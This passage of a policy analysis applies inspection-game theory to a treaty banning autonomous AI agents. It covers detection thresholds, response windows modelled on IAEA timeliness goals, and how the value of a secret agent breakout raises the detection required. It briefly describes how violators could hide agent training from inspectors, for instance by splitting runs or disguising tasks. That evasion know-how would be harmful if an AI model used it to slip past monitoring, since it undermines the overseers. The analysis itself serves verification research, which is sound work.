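The result depends on what the inspector gains from a penalty. Avenhaus applies a similar game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare-dodging is the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors check 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent don't pay. Doubling the fine halves both rates, because the transport authority keeps the fines and has more reason to look for dodgers.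 Penalties for breaking a ban on agents would more often hurt the governments that impose them. If trade sanctions reduced the value of catching a violation from 20 to 10 for the country imposing them, the violation rate in the earlier example would double to 10 percent.

The result that harsher penalties don't affect offending also depends on the inspector checking less in response. In *A Refinement of the Inspection Game*, Pradiptyo (2007) used empirical findings to rework the version of the game that the political scientist George Tsebelis had applied to crime. He found that harsher penalties may affect offending if the authorities keep enforcement at the same level. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension in AI training, where one model solves problems and another audits its answers. Stronger penalties can deter the first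 model from giving persuasive but wrong answers, but they also weaken the second model's incentive to check, so the researchers keep adjusting both models' rewards during training.

An inspector who can commit to a plan does better. If the inspector promises to inspect at the threshold rate or slightly above it, and the other party believes the promise, the other party's best choice is to comply. In the example, inspections continue at 32 percent and violations drop from 5 percent to zero. But the inspector must keep paying for inspections that it expects will find nothing. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel," a randomizing device with probabilities that the other party can verify. An international agency with a budget fixed by treaty comes close to this kind of commitment. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the International Atomic Energy Agency this way, with a number of inspections that it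 does not adjust during the game.

If the inspected party can count visits, though, it can wait for a fixed quota to run out and then violate, as it does in von Stengel's version with several periods. Suppose there are three inspections for twelve months, a violation takes one month, and the penalty equals the gain. Von Stengel's formulas imply that an inspector playing optimally uses the third inspection at least a month before the year ends about 55 percent of the time. Khrushchev's three inspections a year might have had this problem. A tool-only agreement could avoid it by setting a chance of inspection for every month and no annual maximum, but its budget would be unpredictable.

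### Whether violators calculate

The best evidence on how people respond to detection and punishment comes from ordinary crime. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little. Under the formula with Gan's payoffs, raising the chance of detection by a tenth also discourages cheating more than raising the penalty by a tenth, but only modestly.

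People also respond less sharply than the formula suggests. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, wanted to explain why people often comply with rules that officials rarely check. Their laboratory participants did not switch between compliance and violation as abruptly as the theory predicted. Behavior is therefore unlikely to change suddenly at a threshold of 32 percent, and a 28 percent chance of detection would probably deter some people whom the formula counts as cheats.

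These findings apply most directly to individual researchers. An engineer who joins a secret agent project gets a salary and interesting work, but may risk going to prison and losing a career. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the engineer, even if it takes a 50 percent chance to deter the employer. A large project has to recruit many such people. But a government that runs its own project can protect its engineers from prosecution or force them to take part, and an engineer who believes the agent will cure cancer may accept the risk.

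*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) explains the standard economic argument, dating back to Jeremy Bentham, that a large penalty can make up for a small chance of detection. If the authorities catch a quarter of offenders, the fine should be four times the harm. This works poorly for secret AI agent development, because the harm might exceed everything the company owns, and a company that expects to win the race may assume it can pay any fine afterwards. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, a survey study of Australian firms, found that the likelihood of enforcement mattered more than its severity, and concluded that higher sanctions alone were unlikely to improve compliance.

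A company may also be able to move abroad, and a state can refuse to sign. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) argue in *Certainty & Severity of Sanctions* that the option of staying out complicates the trade-off between detection and punishment and can reverse the usual effects. Penalties heavy enough to deter every member might leave the agreement with few members, especially if honest ones fear being punished over a false alarm.

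States are the hardest case, and evidence on crime is of little help in predicting their behavior. No court can sentence a great power, and a few officials may decide to cheat for prestige or out of fear, motives that outsiders can't see. Incentives also differ between states. Avenhaus and Krieger recount a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where administrators wanted to base inspections in several states on detection probabilities alone, despite such differences. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem." A tool-only agreement would face the same objection if it set one detection target for every member. A small country with no prospect of building a decisive agent needs less monitoring than the United States or China, but neither of them is likely to accept a treaty that subjects them to closer monitoring.

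The threshold is still useful, mainly as a warning. If the chance of detection is well below it under any plausible payoffs, a government has no reason to expect restraint, even from a rival that weighs the gains against the risks. A chance above the threshold is weaker evidence that the rival will comply, since the rival may value control more than estimated, or its intelligence chiefs may have told the leader that nobody will find out.

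### Whether inspectors should reveal their methods

A violator acts on the detection probability it believes in. If it thinks the probability is 20 percent when it is really 60, it may start a project that an accurate estimate would have deterred, and inspectors will probably catch it. An overestimate can deter a project that inspectors would probably have missed.

Inspectors have some reason to be open about their methods. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the other party its procedures in advance, and find that under reasonable assumptions the other party then complies. An inspector also gains nothing by committing to an inspection rate if nobody knows about the commitment. Secret capabilities deter only through rumor and past arrests.

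But a violator can use what it learns about inspections to avoid detection. Avenhaus notes that habitual fare-dodgers in Munich often recognize the inspectors before they can check any tickets. An engineer who knew that inspectors looked for long training runs on simulated office work could split up the runs or disguise the tasks. Heavy penalties may make this worse by giving violators more reason to spend money on hiding. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that, when firms can pay to avoid detection, the largest possible fine is always best if inspections are a surprise, but not always if the regulator announces them.

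The inspection rate and the consequences of a violation seem safe to publish, because knowing them doesn't help anyone hide. The date and place of the next visit should stay secret. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) likewise finds that an inspector benefits from being able to commit to random inspections. Whether to publish technical methods is harder to decide, because an accused member state will want to know how inspectors reached their conclusion, and the answer may help the next violator.

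An inspection agency could get some of the benefit of openness by having its inspectors tested. A member government could secretly set up a few harmless mock agent projects, some at declared sites and some elsewhere, and the agency could publish how many its inspectors found without revealing how they found them. A published success rate of 50 percent would convince a would-be violator more than an official's assurance that the agency is vigilant. A rate of 10 percent would embarrass the agency, which would be tempted not to run the test if it feared such a result.

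## How early detection must come

Inspectors can also catch a violator too late. In Gan's example, a violator certain of being caught in the fourteenth month would still cheat if its agent gave it a decisive lead in the twelfth, because it would get the full value of a breakout. The detection probability in the deterrence formula must therefore be the chance of a finding within the response window, which runs from the start of a violation until a response can no longer remove the benefit.

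Late detection still has some deterrent effect within a country, because a court can jail a company's managers two years after the violation. But a rival government has to complete its response before the violator gains a decisive lead. If the violator needs six weeks to gain that lead and the rival needs a month to respond, inspectors have only about two weeks to detect the violation.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

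The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used such deadlines for decades and bases them on how fast a state could make a bomb. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The current values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

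The agency then estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide take 1 to 3 weeks, and plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes 1 to 3 months. Low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months because the state must enrich it further.

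These estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practiced with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA based its older inspection criteria on the premise that it could not rule out such preparations in any country, whatever else it knew about that country. The conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon, so the real interval is a little longer.

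The agency's traditional timeliness goals follow roughly the same order. It aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is looser than the reasoning behind it implies, because a state that took plutonium oxide the day after an inspection could have finished metal parts a week or more before the next one. Weekly inspections would have detected the diversion sooner but cost much more, and most states could not have escaped a response with a single untested bomb.

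The IAEA also sets targets for detection probability, such as the chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. It now chooses these targets state by state and keeps them in internal documents. The glossary gives a modest public example, in which inspectors checking fresh fuel might aim for a 50 percent chance of noticing a gross defect. The agency regards the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect.

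The agency also distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Inspectors checking compliance with a tool-only rule would face both. A developer could switch thousands of copies of a permitted model to autonomous work overnight, or train an agent over a year in runs too small to require reporting. Frequent checks help detect the overnight switch, but detecting the small runs requires careful accounting over a long period.

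### From a probability to a rate

To turn a required probability into a required speed, suppose that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. On any one day, inspectors have a chance of about m/30 of discovering a violation and a chance of 1 − m/30 of missing it. The chance that they miss it every day for w months is (1 − m/30) multiplied by itself 30w times, which is very close to e^(−mw). The detection probability within the window is therefore

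p = 1 − e^(−mw),

and the rate needed to reach a given probability is

m = −ln(1 − p) / w.

The average wait for a finding is 1/m months.

| Detection probability required | Response window | Findings per month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 12 months | 0.032 | 31 months |
| 32% | 1 month | 0.38 | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 0.19 | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 1 month | 2.3 | 13 days |

An average wait of 31 months for detection could deter anyone whose violation pays off after 12, because the timing of detection is random and varies a lot. Nearly a third of detections would come within the first year, just enough to meet Gan's threshold. A government that wants a 90 percent chance of detection within a month needs inspectors who work about 70 times as fast.

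The formula gives inspectors a higher chance of detecting a violation in time than a fixed schedule would. In the earlier example, auditors who visited 8 of 20 sites each year had a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in each annual round. If a violation pays off within a month and the round falls on a random date, the round has only a one-in-twelve chance of coming in time, which reduces the overall chance to 2.7 percent. The auditors would have to make a round every month to bring it back to 32 percent.

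The formula also assumes that a violation is equally easy to find throughout the window. A hidden data center probably leaves most of its traces early, when someone buys the chips and connects the power. But an internal agent may leave almost none until its owner uses it heavily, and most of the window may have passed by then.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, two countries pause AI development while one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas and methods that spread from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch up if the leader stays paused.

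Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve, because doubling the chips doesn't double progress. A secret program that begins later therefore starts with more capacity. The follower needs 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in, even though the leader's visible advantage hasn't changed.

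Inspectors then have to find violations twice as fast to deter them equally well, at 0.067 findings a month instead of 0.032. If they kept the original rate, their chance of detecting a violation in time would fall from 32 percent to 17 percent by the end of the second year. Gan suggests writing a detection standard that tightens over time, or ending the pause sooner. The rising cost of monitoring can also end an agreement.

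Closely matched rivals have less time from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months at the beginning of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years. At first, deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Gan assumes no diffusion in this case, so the follower relies only on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, and the window depends on how large a decisive lead must be. Gan finds that if a decisive lead is a year's worth of full-speed progress, the window starts at 12 months and falls to 3.9 months after two years.

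These lengths rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the share of diffusion to match them. The example also assumes that the leader is beaten once the follower overtakes its paused models. Without that assumption, the follower could cheat undetected for the full 36 months and still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. But the window shrinks in every version of the model that has one, because chips accumulate while research is paused.

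### How long the window is for an agent

A tool-only rule lets both chips and permitted models improve, so its window could shrink faster than Gan's. The window's initial length depends mostly on what the violator already has, as with nuclear material.

Under the assumptions used earlier, training a frontier model from scratch with 10^27 operations would take nine or ten months on 100,000 H100s. Teaching an existing model to work on long tasks can take much less time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 2,048 chips. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which it released in January 2025. This second stage took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips, which is around 5 percent of the chip-hours needed to train V3.

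DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on math and programming questions, which are shorter than an agent's tasks. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it trained on agents' tasks in more than 1,800 simulated environments and used over a tenth as much computing for all the later stages of training as for the first. Other developers have used far more. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computing as the initial training. If these ratios held for a model of 10^27 operations, the agentic stage would take 100,000 H100s about a month at V3.2's ratio and most of a year at Grok 4's.

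Extra chips shorten this stage only up to a point. They let a model attempt more tasks at once, but a ten-hour attempt still takes ten hours, and the model has to learn from one batch before it gets much out of the next. Small violators, however, don't need many chips to begin. Aarne and Petrie point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that tampering with a few chips would be enough to start breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment, whereas breaking rules on AI development would require tampering with a large number.

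The following times are rough estimates for a developer that, like the IAEA's well-prepared state, already has its chips, staff and practice tasks.

| What the violator starts with | What remains to be done | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data | Train a model, then teach it long tasks | Several months to over a year |
| A model that only predicts text | Teach it long tasks | Weeks to months |
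| A coding tool that is already good at long tasks | Write the loop, test it, perhaps train a little more | Days to weeks |
| A finished agent in storage | Start the copies | Hours |

Today's leading models belong in the third row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that doubling rate, they would take about two months to pass the 40-hour limit imagined earlier and about 22 months to reach 2,000 hours, a year of one person's work.

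A violator wouldn't necessarily have a general agent as soon as it had a model with a long time horizon. METR's tasks are largely in software, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Choosing good experiments is a large part of AI research, so an agent that could take over a laboratory may need more than a quick conversion. A quick conversion may be enough for an agent that breaks into computers, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked.

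Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work differs greatly from METR's benchmark. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If Naam is right, the conversion times in the table's third row are too short for an agent running a messy research project, though probably not for one doing many well-defined jobs.

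The window for detection also stays open for some time after the agent exists, because its owner still needs time to gain a decisive lead. Suppose the agent makes research s times as fast, and the owner wins by getting six months ahead of an equal rival. The owner gains s − 1 months of lead every month, so it needs 6 / (s − 1) months. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range behind that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The owner would need 20 months if research were 1.3 times as fast, 6 months if it were twice as fast, 3 months if it were three times as fast, and about 20 days if it were ten times as fast.

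These figures depend on an uncertain estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. AI may not account for all of the acceleration. A rival that followed the rule would also still have good tools, which would reduce the agent owner's advantage and lengthen the window.

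A window of one to seven months seems a reasonable guess for a leading developer that converts a strong tool to speed up research. At a threshold of 32 percent, that means an average wait of 2.6 to 18 months for a finding. An agent meant for a cyberattack could leave much less time, since it needs no research lead and could do damage within days of completion.

### What would lengthen the window

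Governments could limit the growth of computing capacity. Under Gan's assumptions for rivals with equal computing power, the window falls from 4.4 months to 1.2 in two years. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the same equations give a constant window of about 5.1 months. If capacity doubled once a year instead of twice, the window would be 2.4 months after two years. A cap would be expensive because the chips also serve customers, and it would not stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer chips.

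Better secrecy about methods can also help when the follower depends on the leader's ideas. In Gan's main example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the original 12, while halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9. Secrecy does little against a rival that can make the same discoveries by itself.

Permitting only weaker models would probably add more time. The industry took 20 months to get from a one-hour horizon to 27 hours. A violator starting from a one-hour model could copy known methods and might do it faster, but it would have fewer people and need to hide a much larger project. At a 32 percent threshold, stretching the window from one month to ten would cut the required rate of findings by nine-tenths. But everyone else would have to give up the models of the past year and a half, even for uses that involve no agency.

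*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lowering a cap from 30 minutes to 3 would rule out many permitted uses but delay a violator very little.

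A cap on time horizons would also need a wide margin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tested. The horizons were less certain. One plausible kind of error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. A model that passed a test at the legal limit might therefore already be four months beyond it, which could be longer than the response window.

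Governments can also gain time by banning the steps that lead to an agent, as well as the agent itself. The IAEA looks for every step on a path to a weapon, such as diverting spent fuel or reprocessing it in secret. A tool-only rule could forbid unreported data centers above a certain size, or unreported training on long tasks. If a hidden site takes six months to build and the conversion takes one, banning the site itself gives inspectors seven months instead of one, so they need about 0.055 findings a month instead of 0.38. This doesn't help against an internal agent at a declared site, where the chips and the model are already in place. Preparing a response in advance also saves time.

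Models that are already public limit what a cap can achieve, because no government can recall them. Each new release of a strong model with downloadable weights leaves less time to detect any future violator, and no later agreement can fully restore that time.

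## How the value of a secret agent raises the detection required

Gan's 32 percent threshold comes from an example with a fairly modest prize. Complying is worth 2.5 and a successful breakout 3.2, so a state that cheats undetected ends up only 28 percent better off. Many people who worry about secret agents expect the prize to be much larger. The threshold is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, so it rises with the prize. If complying is still worth 2.5 and getting caught 1.0, deterring a breakout worth 5 requires a 63 percent chance of detection. The required chance rises to 83 percent for a breakout worth 10 and 98 percent for a breakout worth 100.

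But whatever makes a breakout more valuable may change the other payoffs too. In Gan's example, the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out, so raising the value of control from 4 to 10 makes complying worth 5.2, racing 2.8 and a breakout 8.0. The threshold is the gain from cheating, 2.8, divided by the gain plus the penalty, 5.2, or 54 percent. Each further unit of value adds 0.35 to the gain and 0.5 to the gain plus the penalty, so the threshold levels off at 0.35 / 0.5, or 70 percent.

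It is also possible that racing becomes more valuable and complying doesn't, because the rule keeps both countries from ever getting the prize.

| Value of a successful breakout | Complying and racing stay the same | Complying and racing both rise | Only racing rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 63% | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 57% | No probability is enough |
| 100 | 98% | 69% | No probability is enough |

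Keeping the other payoffs the same fits the view that an agent is valuable mainly to someone who has it alone. If two rivals both have agents, their advantages cancel out, and a race leaves each about where it was. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, contrasts gradual improvement in AI with abrupt improvement, in which a small lead could be decisive. The detection thresholds near 100 percent apply to the abrupt case.

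Payoffs that rise together fit a temporary pause like Gan's, after which both countries build advanced AI and each expects a share of the benefits. They would also fit a tool-only rule if tools could eventually deliver most of what agents can. If the rule is permanent and only agents can deliver the largest benefits, complying means giving those benefits up. In that case, once a breakout is worth more than 7.2, both countries would rather race openly than keep the agreement, however good the inspections are.

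Nobody has measured how much a state would gain from a secret agent. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value victory 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation, depending on how much it would have anyway. A state content with what it has would value victory only slightly more than cooperation. They consider a ratio of 1.5 reasonable. If a breakout is worth 1.5 times as much as complying, after allowing for its risks, and the other payoffs stay fixed, deterrence requires a 45 percent chance of catching a violator in time. The required chance rises to 63 percent if a breakout is worth twice as much as complying, and to 94 percent if it is worth ten times as much.

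### What an agent adds to permitted tools

A state gains from secretly building an agent only to the extent that the agent can do more than the tools the state may legally use. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agents would be better than tools at both getting things done and learning.

Waiting for human approval slows a tool AI down. If approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. This delay matters more as the software improves. Suppose a research task takes nine days of AI work and one day of human checking. Removing the person saves one day in ten. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 1.9 days with the checking and 0.9 without it, so removing the person more than doubles the speed. Branwen adds that people eventually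 become bad at checking. By about 2007, chess teams made up of humans and computers were increasingly losing games because of the humans' mistakes.

Agents can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly a thousand tests if it picked temperatures at random, but about ten if each test halved the remaining range. Branwen's best-known example is AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

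The argument about learning is less of a problem for a tool-only rule than it looks, because Branwen counts as agency many things the rule would permit, such as a network's choice of which part of an image to focus on. AlphaGo has no goals outside a game of Go, and a developer could use similar training to make a better tool. The argument about speed applies more directly, because the rule requires human direction. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues the opposite view, that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

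So far, AI developers have moved toward agents much as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes one such agent, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. With access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. It isn't clear how much of this increase came from the model's agency, since a tool that only pointed out suspicious code might have found many of the same bugs.

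A secret agent's most valuable use is probably automating AI research, because each improvement can speed up the next. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes a potential runaway loop. But a violator gains only to the extent that its agent outperforms the rival's permitted tools. If the agent doubles the speed of research but permitted tools make the rival's research 1.5 times as fast, the violator needs a year to build a six-month lead, rather than the six months it would need if the rival had no such tools.

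An agent that does research doesn't need customers, which makes it attractive to hide. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company might keep its best system for research and sell weaker models to pay for it. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could monitor them completely and erase the AIs' memories. The post calls such a project plausible but somewhat unlikely, partly because the company might have to raise $10 billion to $100 billion without showing its best work publicly.

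### Whether a short lead is decisive

A secret AI agent is worth much more if a lead of a few months is enough to dominate a rival permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive," because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

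Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine the threat of nuclear retaliation. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help do this by making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. A country could then do a century's worth of research in a decade, and might learn to find the submarines that its rivals rely on to survive a first strike. But six months at that speed would yield only five years' worth of progress, and the country would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

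Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that an actor with very advanced AI could plausibly dominate rivals who had only today's AI, but perhaps not rivals who were only slightly behind. They add that slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly anyone could manufacture new weapons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode quickly as methods spread and computing becomes more efficient.

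Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If that's right, a six-month lead is not yet decisive. Aschenbrenner has in mind a time when six months could contain years' worth of progress, so this doesn't refute him. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous," and that an advantage in computing power compounds into a durable lead. But it considers the word "race" misleading, because there may be no finish line after which one side has won.

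Both sides could be right under different conditions. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower. It found that early leads fade when technology spreads or capital is slow to adjust, but that even modest leads grow into dominance once feedback is strong enough. Self-improving AI is one source of feedback. Others are learning from the data that deployed systems generate and investing profits in more infrastructure. The other two depend on wide use, so the owner of a secret agent would have to rely mainly on self-improvement.

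A violator who doubts that a lead would last has less reason to cheat. Suppose an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 if it turns out to be decisive and otherwise ends in an ordinary race worth 1.0. Even with no inspectors, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that the breakout is decisive exceeds 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. That threshold falls to 17 percent if a decisive breakout is worth 10, and to 1.5 percent if it is worth 100. A government that expects an enormous prize might therefore cheat even if its own experts think the lead would probably fade.

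### What makes a secret agent worth less

Hiding a project usually means running it on fewer chips. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1 percent of a leading laboratory's computing power would work at a tenth of the laboratory's speed. An agent that doubled the project's speed would raise it to only a fifth of the laboratory's. That could be enough during a pause, when the laboratory makes no progress. Under a tool-only rule, though, the laboratory keeps improving its tools, and the hidden project would fall further behind unless it could copy the improvements or concentrate on something narrow, such as breaking into computers.

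The square root relationship between computing and research speed is an assumption. If extra chips add less to speed than this, a small project is at less of a disadvantage. For example, if speed rose with the 0.3 power of computing, 1 percent of the chips would give a quarter of the speed rather than a tenth. An internal agent at a declared site doesn't have this disadvantage, because it can use the developer's own chips.

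Using an agent openly can also give it away. If a state fields weapons or sells products far beyond what tools could have designed, its rivals will want to know how it got them. Discoveries are easier to hide than products. Pruet and colleagues warn that rivals may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data center. They recall that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. But GCHQ's lead didn't last, because outside researchers found the same method independently. A violator who saves its discoveries for one surprise gets little from them in the meantime, and a rival may make the same discoveries first.

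A violator also faces danger from its own agent. In Gan's example, a lone breakout carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that put the chance above 34 percent would prefer to comply even if nobody could ever detect the agent. At 30 percent, it would still be tempted to break out, but a 12 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

Few governments are likely to be that pessimistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk from racing to superintelligence, based on surveys of AI researchers. A 15 percent risk from a lone breakout would raise Gan's threshold to 39 percent. But the paper also allows the harm from a catastrophe to far exceed the value of victory. In Gan's terms, a country that valued its survival at 8 (twice the value of control) instead of 1 would gain nothing from even an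 undetected breakout at the original 20 percent risk. Such a country might also be too afraid of a race to respond when someone else cheated.

In the model Roussel and colleagues use, two states that fear catastrophe enough will both pause out of self-interest. With somewhat less fear, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Sometimes the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Inspectors would then have to concentrate on the follower.

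All of this depends on how much danger the violator sees. Officials who want an agent may persuade themselves that their own engineers are unusually careful, or that a rival will build one anyway. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses. Governments could try to correct such beliefs by sharing evidence about accidents, including embarrassing ones, though a rival may suspect that the evidence is meant to scare it off.

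### Reducing the temptation

Permitting capable tools reduces what a state can gain by secretly developing an agent, because it can already use the tools to develop medicines and design chips. Suppose better tools raise the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.8 but add nothing to the value of a breakout or a race, because agents can already do what the tools do. The detection threshold then falls from 32 percent to 0.4 / 2.2, or 18 percent.

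Unfortunately, the same tools also speed up the development of agents. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says language models will accelerate later agents. It raises the possibility of slowing down tools and speeding up agents, so that agents arrive before there are very strong models for them to use. *Tools want to become agents* says that a capable tool, asked for the best plan to achieve a goal, may recommend using itself as an agent, since it is among its owner's most useful resources.

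According to the formula for the rate of findings, lowering the threshold from 32 to 18 percent reduces the number of findings inspectors need each month only if the response window keeps at least 52 percent of its length. If better tools shortened the window from ten months to one, inspectors would need about 0.20 findings a month instead of 0.038, or five times as many, even with the lower threshold. Tools that were excellent at particular sciences but poor at long tasks would be safer to permit, if developers can separate the two abilities.

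Governments can also share the benefits of AI with countries that comply. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND proposed a strategy for the United States that includes investing in sharing those benefits and in technology to verify agreements. Sharing deters cheating only by giving a violator something to lose if caught, because the violator keeps receiving the benefits until then. If the benefits are worth 0.5, they raise the value of complying and of an undetected breakout equally, so the gain from cheating stays at 0.7. The penalty rises from 1.5 to 2.0, which lowers the threshold to 26 percent. If a violator keeps the benefits even after being caught, the threshold doesn't change.

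Which country receives more of the benefits also matters. If the leader expects 60 percent of strategic control and the follower 40 percent, Gan's payoffs give a threshold of 17 percent for the leader and 43 percent for the follower. Benefits would then help most if they went to the follower. But Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions to the leader, because a leader that expects to win a race may refuse to join an agreement. Negotiators might have to offer benefits to both countries, so that the leader joins and the follower complies.

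Gan proposes that both countries commit to the same safety research for as long as they comply. In the example, this makes compliance safer, which raises its value to 2.6 and lowers the threshold to about 27 percent. The calculation assumes that a violator returns to its own weaker safety program as soon as it cheats. A secret violator could presumably keep what it had already learned, which would make its breakout safer too.

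Making a breakout less decisive may do more than any of these. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If such defenses left a successful violator with 90 percent of strategic control instead of all of it, Gan's threshold would fall from 32 to 20 percent. At 80 percent of control, it would fall to 4 percent. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. However, a government that keeps to a tool-only rule may struggle to build some of these defenses, because requiring a person to approve every step makes it hard to repair software as fast as an agent can attack it.

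## How much detection current methods could deliver

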